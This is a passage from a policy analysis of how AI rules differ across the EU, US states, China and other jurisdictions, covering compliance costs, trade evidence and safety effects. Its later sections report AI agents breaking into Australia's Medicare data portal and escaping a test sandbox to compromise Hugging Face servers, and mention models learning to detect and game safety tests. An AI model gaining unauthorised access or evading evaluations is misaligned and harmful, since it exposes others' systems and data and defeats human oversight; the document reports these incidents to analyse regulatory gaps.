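The federal row is empty, but the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists these efforts up to late November.

In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comment on a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. An executive order or a policy statement can't repeal a state law by itself, though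 courts might accept the commission's argument. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any court had ruled on the challenges to it.

Congress could override the states more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for companies that only use AI.

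In the example, the bill would therefore mainly affect rules on the model, like California's, not Colorado's duties on employers. Even that effect is uncertain, because on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That version is more likely to pass the House once Democrats take control in January.

### Conflicts, duplicates and gaps

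AI rules differ between jurisdictions in three ways. Duties conflict when complying with one breaches another. They duplicate each other when they have the same aim but require different paperwork. There is a gap when one jurisdiction regulates something that another doesn't.

True conflicts are rare in this example, and the most plausible one is inside the United States. The executive order asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that forces changes to an AI's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. If a state required the hiring tool to adjust its scores so that it recommended men and women at equal rates, and the Commission treated adjusted scores as deceptive, the software firm could not obey both. But Colorado's 2024 law required reasonable care, not equal rates, and the state had already repealed it when the Commission made its proposal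 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The privacy group EPIC also argues that the Commission has no power to override state law.

A company can usually avoid the apparent conflict between China's political content rules and laws that protect free speech by running a separate Chinese service or staying out of China. Territorial laws conflict in the strict sense only when two of them govern the same act. Otherwise, they prevent the company from offering a single global version of its product, which is a real loss but easier to solve than a strict conflict.

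Some tensions arise within a single legal system. The software firm may need data on ethnicity to find out whether the hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for using it to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Duplicate requirements are much easier to find. The developer has to document for both the EU and California how it handles severe risks, and report serious incidents to both under different definitions. The EU and China require machine-readable marks on text. The EU, South Korea and, from January, Colorado require a notice that the user is dealing with an AI.

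A single job applicant could trigger duplicate duties under two states' laws. Colorado's law covers anyone whom a business assesses for an opportunity in the state, while California's privacy rules protect California residents. If a Californian applies for a job in Denver, an employer covered by both laws might have to send two notices about the same score, though nothing prevents it from sending both.

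The rules have more gaps for the hiring tool than for the chatbot. No American state in the example requires the software firm to report a serious failure of the tool to a regulator, and Colorado doesn't require bias testing before sale. Neither US federal law nor Japanese law adds AI-specific duties that carry penalties. Almost all of the EU AI Act's duties for hiring tools take effect only in December 2027.

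Duplicate duties are the most common result in the example, followed closely by gaps. This is partly because the example uses a large developer. If a small company had trained the model with a hundredth of the computing power, it would fall below the thresholds in the EU, California and South Korea, and many of the duplicates would become gaps.

### One word, several meanings

Some of these differences can be hard to see because regulators use the same terms. At the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, an adviser from the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk" AI, according to the United Nations transcript. She said that the EU defines risk largely by use, that American definitions, where they exist, are mostly sectoral and voluntary, and that other countries rely on algorithm registration and content labels. One model could be high-risk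 in one country, lightly regulated in another and subject to a government filing in a third.

The hiring tool example supports most of her point, although "any two" is too strong. The EU's "high-risk" category and South Korea's "high-impact" category both include hiring, so they overlap under different names. Colorado used the EU's term in 2024 and dropped it in 2026, but it still regulates hiring. Matching laws only by their labels would miss the overlap in both cases.

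The adviser also described fragmentation within countries. A government may regulate AI strictly in banking because it already has a banking regulator, but lack equivalent oversight in sectors where no agency is responsible. She thought this was easier to fix than differences between countries. The month before, the UAE had merged three bodies responsible for AI, digital government and data.

Colorado's new AI law partly avoids duplicating existing rules. Lenders that turn someone down must already send a notice under federal credit law, and the state law accepts that notice if it contains the required information. Schools can similarly use their existing procedures for student records, but the law has no such provision for employers. The Future of Privacy Forum asked the attorney general to align definitions, notices and consumer rights with those in Colorado's privacy law, according to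 *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. In late October, business groups were still complaining that the draft rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### Measuring divergence across many texts

A single example can't show whether it is typical. Several groups have tried to compare large numbers of AI rules, but they have mostly measured which subjects the texts cover.

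The largest attempt uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, its researchers and others from MIT had five language models and six human reviewers classify the same six documents. Based on the results, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort over 950 documents by risk, industry and other categories. The most covered risks were governance failures, security weaknesses and lack of transparency, while the least covered included interactions among many AI agents and the economic devaluation of human work. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that took the total past 1,000 documents and added categories such as legislative status.

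Six documents are a very small sample for choosing a classifier to use on 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* acknowledges that a systematic validation is still under way and that most of the documents come from the United States. The predominance of US documents probably affects the results more. Government administration and national security were among the most covered sectors, which could simply reflect how much American agencies write about their own use of AI.

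The map also can't show whether rules are compatible. Two texts that both cover transparency would look alike in it, even if they used the word as differently as the ISO standard and the AI Act do. Transparency is widely covered, which is consistent with the many duplicate notices in the hiring and chatbot example, but this doesn't show that a notice written for one set of rules would satisfy another.

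*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) covers fewer legal texts in more detail, comparing five on eleven measures, including enforcement, sanctions and the involvement of outside groups. It finds that China and the United States regulated particular technologies, such as generative AI, while the EU, Canada and Brazil combined that approach with rules for particular uses.

That study was meant to cover only binding rules, but its sample includes bills and is now out of date. The American text was Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. The Canadian and Brazilian texts were only bills, and Faveri and colleagues report that Canada's died when Parliament was prorogued. This leaves the EU's Act and China's measures as the two laws in the sample. Counting bills alongside laws can exaggerate the differences that companies face.

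*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws and other governance texts against 29 types of risk, from zero if a text ignored the risk to three if it had both provisions and a means of enforcing them. The average was 0.64. This is one person's scoring, and a low average is partly inevitable because few texts try to cover every risk. Economic and social risks scored close to zero in almost every text, which is a more useful finding than the average because it suggests a gap that other texts don't fill.

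A better measure of fragmentation would count how many duties under one law a company could meet for a product with evidence it had already prepared for the same product under another law. None of these studies does that. This count would take lawyers and engineers much longer than sorting documents by subject, and they would have to repeat it whenever either law changed.

### Where the rules are converging

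The rules are most similar in older privacy laws. The EU, China and South Korea all give people some protection against important decisions made entirely by software. Colorado and California are adding similar rights in January 2027, though with different triggers and exceptions. A hiring tool with a competent human reviewer and a way to appeal would meet much of what all five jurisdictions require. More jurisdictions are also requiring that users be told when they are dealing with an AI.

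Experts who met in April 2026 went further, seeing the remaining divergence as mostly about language and infrastructure, not goals. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the meeting, which was held under rules of anonymity. One speaker distinguished real from apparent divergence, which arises when governments move in the same direction at different speeds. The participants also considered the OECD's principles and definition of AI among the closest things to a universal reference point, although shared wording alone doesn't show that the OECD caused the similarity.

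Rules on chatbot notices differ mostly in wording. The differences are more substantial for China's content rules and for penalties, where Japan has none and the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. In these areas, governments have made different choices about what to forbid and how hard to enforce it.

Some of the convergence in 2026 came from governments removing or delaying duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat, the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's delay to worries about overregulation. In the short term, these changes bring Europe and Colorado closer to Japan and the federal government, because all of them now have fewer active duties for hiring tools than their legislators had planned or considered. But the EU has only postponed its pre-market checks, while Colorado has abandoned its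 impact assessments, so the gap between them is due to widen again in December 2027.

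## What do differing rules cost, and who pays?

A company selling an AI product in eight countries would have compliance costs even if all eight had the same law, because it would still have to test and document the product once. Fragmentation adds only the work caused by differences between the laws. Many of the figures quoted in debates about AI rules measure the cost of having rules at all, so they don't support the UN's argument for preventing fragmentation, however large they are.

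### A simple model

Suppose it costs a company F to comply with one jurisdiction's AI rules from scratch. The company sells in N jurisdictions with equally demanding rules, and in each one after the first it can reuse a share s of the work. Its total cost is:

F × (1 + (N − 1)(1 − s))

Complying with the rules in the first jurisdiction costs the company F. Each additional jurisdiction costs F × (1 − s), where 1 − s is the share of the work the company has to do again. If s is 1, the company pays F once and can sell everywhere. F is therefore the cost of having rules at all, and any cost above F comes from the differences between them.

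The table uses invented figures, with F = $100,000 and N = 8.

| | Company reuses 20% (s = 0.2) | Company reuses 80% (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $660,000 | $240,000 |
| Part due to differences | $560,000 | $140,000 |
| Total as a share of $2 million in revenue | 33% | 12% |
| Total as a share of $2 billion in revenue | 0.033% | 0.012% |

The company with $2 million in revenue would probably give up on most of these markets if it could reuse only 20% of its work, while the cost would hardly affect the company with $2 billion. The larger company's products may be harder to assess, but its costs would have to be a thousand times the smaller company's to take up the same share of revenue.

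Under the model, some countries might also go without a product. Each additional market costs $80,000 to enter when s is 0.2, and $20,000 when s is 0.8. A company that expects to earn $50,000 in a small country would enter only in the second case. Even rules that aren't strict can keep a product out of a small market if they differ enough from other countries' rules.

Governments can also cut compliance costs without raising s, by making their rules cheaper to follow or repealing them, but the model leaves out any protection the public would lose. Harmonisation could raise costs. If the eight countries agreed on a single rule that cost $700,000 to meet, a company selling in all of them would pay more than it did under eight different rules with little reuse.

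### Evidence from trade in services

The best measurements of what differing rules cost come from trade in services, which has little to do with AI. In a 2016 OECD paper, *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)*, Hildegunn Nordås compared countries' regulations pair by pair. For each sector, she calculated the weighted share of regulatory measures on which two countries differed, so a score of 0 means their rules match on every measure she counted.

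Nordås scored how much rules differ between countries and found that a score lower by 0.05 was associated with 2.5% higher services exports on average. Among countries with few restrictions on trade, she estimated that a difference of 0.26, the average score, costs exporters as much as a tariff of 20% to 75%. That range is very wide, and some of the association could run the other way, since countries that trade heavily have more reason to align their rules. But she did measure differences between rules, which most of the AI studies don't do.

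The benefit of similar rules depends on how restrictive they are. According to an article on the OECD results posted by marten (2016) on the finance site CFI.co, similar rules help trade by removing duplicate compliance work. Once restrictions reach about 0.5 on the OECD's index, however, harmonisation discourages trade. This makes sense, because if two countries both ban foreign law firms, their rules are identical but prevent them from trading legal services.

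An earlier OECD paper by Henk Kox and Nordås, *Services Trade and Domestic Regulation*, supports the structure of the simple model. They argued that when rules differ, firms often have to pay the cost of entry again in every new market. They found that differing rules had a fairly large negative effect on whether firms entered a market and on how much they then sold there.

### Models of divergent data rules

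AI companies depend on moving data across borders, so studies of data rules are more relevant here. The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) simulates world trade under four hypothetical futures. In the simulation, stricter rules make exporting more expensive, while safeguards make customers more willing to buy. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the scenarios, not part of the OECD and WTO's results.

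| Scenario | Change in world GDP | Do countries' rules on data flows differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Every country removes its rules on data flows | Falls by nearly 1% | No |
| Every country allows flows with safeguards | Rises by 1.77% | Somewhat, as two kinds of safeguard remain |
| Rival blocs restrict flows to each other | Falls by more than 1% | Yes |
| Every country restricts flows to all others | Falls by 4.5% | No |

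In the last scenario, which the OECD and WTO call "full fragmentation", every country has the same strict rule. That rule fragments the market for data, so the 4.5% loss is a cost of restriction. The scenario with rival blocs is a better guide to the cost of differing rules, although its result also includes the effect of strict rules. The best result comes when countries keep somewhat different safeguards that all let data through, which is close to what the UN means by interoperability.

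These numbers are also less precise than the decimal places suggest. The economists based some of their assumptions on a 2022 online questionnaire that 85 businesses in 32 economies completed. About a third of the respondents said they didn't know what the rules on data flows cost them or how much they gained. The OECD and WTO say they aren't trying to measure the effect of current rules precisely.

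They also cite a 2023 study of AI itself by Sun and Trefler, which found that adopting AI raised a service's number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. The study again measured how strict the rules were, not how much they differed.

### The survey of financial firms

The largest estimate for a single industry comes from a survey of banks, insurers and other financial firms by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, a business lobby group. Respondents said differing regulations cost them 5% to 10% of annual revenue on average, and IFAC (2018) reported a worldwide total of more than $780 billion a year.

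The Spanish edition of the survey report, IFAC's *Falta de armonización normativa* (2019), is based on a poll of 251 compliance officers, risk managers and senior executives in 16 countries in July and August 2017. Three-quarters called the cost material or very material to their institution's results. About half said their institution had less to spend on managing risk as a result, which would be worrying because regulators wrote the rules to reduce risk.

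The 5% to 10% is the respondents' own estimate, not a measurement, and the $780 billion extends their estimates to the whole industry. The cost question also covered unclear regulation and the difficulty of finding information about requirements, which would cost money even in one country. Still, the survey shows that compliance staff in a heavily regulated industry regard differences between rules as a serious expense. AI companies have had far fewer rules to comply with, so the percentage can't be applied to them.

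### Where the 11% to 44% figure comes from

In their report for CEIMIA, a Montreal research centre, Faveri and colleagues write that interoperability between AI rules can help ensure fair market access. They support this with a finding from the Asia-Pacific that digital trade rules increase trade flows "by between 11% and 44% in successive years".

The quotation is accurate, but it comes from a study of digital trade rules, APEC's *Economic Impact of Adopting Digital Trade Rules* (2023), which the consultancy Access Partnership produced with support from Australia's foreign ministry. The study covers 13 kinds of provision in trade agreements, none of which concerns AI. Electronic invoicing had one of the biggest effects, at about 40% over three years. Provisions against spam added 32.5% to the trade in goods and services ordered online over two years, and privacy provisions added 11.2%.

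The range covers only individual provisions with a statistically significant positive effect, and APEC warns that these effects can't be added together. On average, each additional provision was associated with a 2.3% increase in services that companies can deliver online. The consultants found no significant overall relationship for things people order online. Some provisions, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, may also work by increasing customers' trust, which is as much a reason to have rules as to make them match across countries.

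Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the CEIMIA report. Google sells AI products around the world and would benefit from compatible rules. Faveri and colleagues disclose the funding, declare no conflicts of interest and say their findings don't necessarily reflect Google.org's views. The figure is weak evidence about AI regardless of who funded the report.

### What it costs to comply with the EU's AI Act

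The many cost estimates for the AI Act concern F, the cost of complying with one set of rules. Mueller's report for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, predicted that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank whose work Mueller had used, objected. They had estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping products up to standard, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller seems to have added a year's maintenance to the top of the setup range. CEPS (2021) pointed out that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less.

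The European Commission left this expense out of its own assessment. Its staff argued that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A medical device manufacturer may well have one, but a new software firm might not. For a firm with €2 million in annual revenue, setting up such a system would cost between a tenth and a sixth of that revenue, based on the CEPS range.

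The total cost to the economy also depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk. The FII Institute reports that the Commission expected 5% to 15% to qualify, while nearly a third of AI start-ups in one study thought their own systems would. Some of those start-ups may have been preparing for rules that didn't apply to them.

The burden looks much lighter for the companies that build general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put their compliance costs at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model. To avoid underestimating, the think tank assumed San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months and a failed first external evaluation. However, its estimate was for an article in the European Parliament's draft, not the final law.

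*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, that compliance could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. It adds that complying with several jurisdictions' rules will increase that percentage. This is probably right, but the size of the increase depends on s. With eight equally demanding jurisdictions, the multiplier could be from one, if all the work is reusable, to eight, if none is. None of these estimates of the Act's costs includes a figure for s.

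### Studies of AI rules in particular

Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, comes closest to measuring the extra work from differing AI rules, but the study is weak. It examines the rules for organisations that operate across Canada and counts five regimes with different requirements for AI. Etemad says organisations report that assessing a system separately for each jurisdiction takes 12 to 16 weeks and produces three to five disconnected sets of documents, without taking advantage of what the requirements have in common.

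This suggests that organisations repeat some work they could reuse. But the figures don't give a value for s, because they don't separate the repeated work from the work each regime requires. Etemad also works for Scitus Solutions, the company whose compliance framework the paper presents, so he has an interest in showing that separate assessments are wasteful. A study of the reusable share by researchers with no commercial interest in the result would be very useful.

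Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, give better evidence that the rules differ but don't estimate what this costs. They compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and sorted the contents into 70 kinds of requirement. Governments that agreed on a principle often implemented it with different duties. For example, China and the EU both addressed fairness with rules on discrimination and data protection, but China added content moderation while the EU added human oversight.

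Most of the direct evidence on AI is about the cost of having rules at all, and most of the good evidence on the cost of differing rules comes from other industries. We can reasonably infer that differing AI rules also raise costs, because companies have to repeat work just as they do in those industries, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Who pays

Small firms pay the most relative to their size. *Firm Heterogeneity in Services Trade* (Benz, Rouzet and Spinelli, 2019) used data on individual firms in eight rich countries and found that barriers to services trade disproportionately held back smaller, less productive and first-time exporters, but had no effect on the export decisions of the largest firms. The study measured how restrictive the rules were, but any cost a firm must pay before its first sale should have a similar effect.

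Research on the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, has produced similar findings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and a 0.1% to 0.6% rise in production costs. These averages are modest, and the more robust finding is that small firms bore the cost while large firms benefited from the resulting market concentration.

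Large companies can therefore gain from fragmentation even as they complain about it. Faveri and colleagues give the example of mobile phones in the 1990s, when two incompatible network standards helped companies like Nokia and Qualcomm by keeping out smaller manufacturers that couldn't afford to support both. Big AI developers might similarly benefit from a dozen compliance regimes if their smaller competitors can't manage more than two.

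Gill also expected differing rules to burden researchers, but there is much less evidence about them. The concern is plausible for researchers who publish models for free, since they have no sales to cover the cost of compliance. They can also lose access to other people's work. The FII Institute says the largest provider of open models held back releases from the EU in 2024 and 2025 because it feared regulatory risk.

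Users lose out when a product arrives late or never. Fritz and Giardini report that Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store, and OpenAI left China in 2024. Apple also kept its own AI features out of Europe at first, citing competition rules, though they reached iPhones in the EU in 2025.

These cases show that companies withhold products, but they are weak evidence that differing rules are the reason. Apple objected to what European competition law required, and it might have objected just as much if every country had the same law. Differing rules do make withholding easier, because a company can skip one market and sell in the rest, whereas under a uniform rule it would have to comply or sell nowhere. The EU is too large for most companies to skip permanently, so small countries with unusual rules are probably at greater risk of losing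 access to products.

Poorer countries may have the most to gain from more compatible rules. In the OECD and WTO's simulation, moving to open data flows with safeguards raised GDP by over 4% in low and lower-middle income economies, more than twice the world average. But data on actual trade is scarcest for these countries. According to *Addressing Regulatory Barriers to Trade in Services in Latin America*, research on differing services rules has mostly covered OECD members.

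### Do companies exaggerate the costs?

Companies have a reason to exaggerate compliance costs, because governments may weaken or delay rules they think are too expensive. When the European Commission proposed linking the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the availability of standards, it warned that missing standards and delays in appointing regulators could significantly increase compliance costs. The concern was reasonable, but the EU's later decision to postpone the rules also shows that arguments about cost can win concessions.

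Some industry figures are unreliable. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. It reports that regulation had led 58% of European and British developers to delay launches, compared with 44% of American ones. It also claims that late access to AI models costs the average European or British firm using AI up to $313,000 a year in lost savings.

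ACT's calculation of the $313,000 leaves out the size of the saving from AI, which was a median of 8.9% in its own survey. ACT multiplies a firm's median operating expenses, $1.75 million, by 18%. That percentage combines the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays and two assumptions about how much of the saving firms would lose to a delay. Including the 8.9% would reduce the loss from a year's delay to about $28,000.

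Despite errors like this, there is evidence that differing rules have costs. Nordås used trade data, not companies' estimates of their own hardship, and found less trade where rules differ more. Governments also have reasons to choose low figures for laws they have proposed. The Commission left quality management systems out of its estimate, which made the AI Act look cheaper than it would be for a firm without one.

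The remedy a company prefers is a useful clue to what it objects to. A common reporting format or shared definitions would reduce duplication while letting regulators keep their safety limits unchanged. The financial firms in IFAC's survey asked for roughly that, including better-aligned definitions and less duplicate reporting. ACT asks for faster access to AI models, lighter rules for small firms and more room for experiments. None of its recommendations would make European and American rules more compatible, so it mainly objects to how strict European rules are.

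## Do differing rules make AI less safe?

In Geneva, Gill listed safety before cost among the effects of fragmentation. Differing rules could plausibly make AI less safe in three ways. Developers might do risky work wherever the rules are weakest. A developer in one country might cause harm in another, whose regulators can't act against it. And regulators might never hear about a failure already known elsewhere.

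Differing rules are easy to confuse with a simpler problem, which is that most countries have few binding safety rules for AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. If two countries both lack a safety rule, their laws already agree on that point, and making them more compatible would not protect anyone.

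### Do developers move to where rules are weak?

Good evidence of harmful arbitrage would show that a developer moved an activity, that weaker rules were a reason for the move, and that the activity was more dangerous as a result.

One of the clearest cases is Uber's move of its self-driving car tests from California to Arizona. In December 2016, Uber began testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the distracted safety driver, but it also faulted Uber's risk procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber moved because of the permit requirement, but it's less certain that the move made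 the testing more dangerous. California also allowed tests with a safety driver, so the same crash could have happened there.

Banking has much better data. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) found that banks moved money towards countries with fewer regulations. The effect was significantly stronger where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well, so lax rules alone didn't attract much money. In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) looked at risk directly and found that tighter restrictions on banks' activities at home were associated with looser lending standards abroad.

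The location of AI computing power suggests that weak rules alone don't attract much AI development either. According to the Costa Rican co-chair in the United Nations transcript, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has another 15%. Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024, although many of its governments have little or no AI regulation. Developers need chips, electricity, engineers and investors more than they need a lenient regulator. This is only mildly reassuring, because the country with the most computing power is also one of the more lenient. The US federal government imposes no AI-specific duties on developers, so they have little reason to leave.

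Many AI laws also limit arbitrage by applying to any company that sells in the jurisdiction, wherever it is based. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to follow the EU's AI Act if it wants European customers. Moving helps most with work that has no customers yet, such as training a model and testing it internally. A law that takes effect only when a product goes on sale doesn't cover that work.

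Staggered releases, like Meta's delay of its AI tools in the EU, show that people in strict markets get products later, but not that differing rules make anyone less safe. To show that, a researcher would have to find that users elsewhere received a version with fewer safeguards, or were harmed by flaws that the company fixed before the European launch.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself.) OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

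The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records or personal information.

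Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia, which runs Medicare, holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to ANAO, the national audit office.

It took three months for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

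| Stage | Dates | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| The prime minister's office finds out | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A proper contact point in government |

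OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. A reporting law can't speed up detection much, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The Australians hadn't noticed the breach either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

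Kwon also said that OpenAI then waited another month because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, and he accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner. He didn't blame conflicting laws or uncertainty about which regulator to call.

OpenAI did pick a poor channel. At 2:42 in the morning, it emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's department (PM&C) criticises both sides in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, not for novel incidents like this one.

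### Was the duty to report different, or missing?

Nothing in the timeline suggests that differing rules caused the delay. If they had, OpenAI might have reported the breach to an American regulator that couldn't pass the report on, for example, or held back because two countries' deadlines or definitions conflicted.

The better explanation is that no law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. The PM&C review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents, which suggests that no suitable duty already existed. Australia's scheme for reporting data breaches covers personal information, and OpenAI had found no sign that its agent had accessed any.

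California's frontier AI law wouldn't have filled the gap, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also failed to cover another OpenAI hack, which the company disclosed on 21 July. An agent broke out of a sealed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing the narrower one. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, now calls that a mistake.

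Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the developer and the victim were in the same country, and the law still didn't cover the incident. This is strong evidence that the main problem was a missing legal duty, because differences between countries' rules can't explain a gap within one country.

A legal duty to report would have helped, but perhaps less than Australian politicians hope. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But legal duties don't guarantee speed. Services Australia itself must tell the privacy regulator about serious data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI may have reported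 faster than that, even without a clear duty to do so.

Albanese described the hack in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*) and used it to argue for global safeguards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). The hack is better evidence for a national law, which he announced in November, than for global safeguards. But an Australian law would mainly protect Australians. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a victim in a country without a reporting law still depends on the company's goodwill to find out.

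Differences between countries' rules could start to matter as governments fill this gap. If 30 countries each write their own reporting duty, a company in the middle of an investigation might have to file 30 forms with different deadlines and definitions. It would then have a stronger reason for delay than OpenAI had in August.

### Could Australia hold OpenAI responsible?

The best evidence for the accountability gap Gill described would be a case in which a regulator had a suitable rule but couldn't enforce it because the developer was abroad.

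In the Medicare case, the content of Australian law was at least as big an obstacle as its reach, so the case doesn't fit that description well. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks in without anyone asking it to. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". One proposal from the review is a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

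Distance was less of a problem. OpenAI apologised publicly, and Kwon travelled from the United States to answer questions. The planned law will cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a new regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). OpenAI wants Australian customers, so it has good reason to comply.

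Poorer countries with smaller markets would have less influence. Even the Australian review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in the country to "maximise leverage" over them. But a government that is courting a company for investment may be reluctant to fine it.

Accountability is probably hardest to enforce when there is no company to summon. If someone in a third country downloads an open model and uses it to attack a hospital, the victim's government may not be able to identify the attacker, let alone fine them. Similar AI laws in all three countries would help a little, but police cooperation and extradition would help more.

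### The case for letting rules differ

So far, this has treated differences as harmless at best. There is also a serious argument that they make AI safer.

Nobody knows yet which AI rules work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Differing rules help governments manage this dilemma because some can act early while others wait, and each can learn from the results. California's law had been in force for less than a year when the Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in it. Australia can now write a broader duty without repeating the mistake. If the whole world had adopted California's definition by treaty, every country would have the same gap, and dozens of governments would have to agree before anyone could fix it.

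A shared safety test has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any given test. If every country relies on the same test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the danger. If two countries use independent tests, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Real tests share blind spots, so the true figure would be between 4% and 20%. A second test could also catch problems that the first wasn't designed to find. The Costa Rican co-chair said in Geneva that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data, a problem that a regulator working only in English would probably miss.

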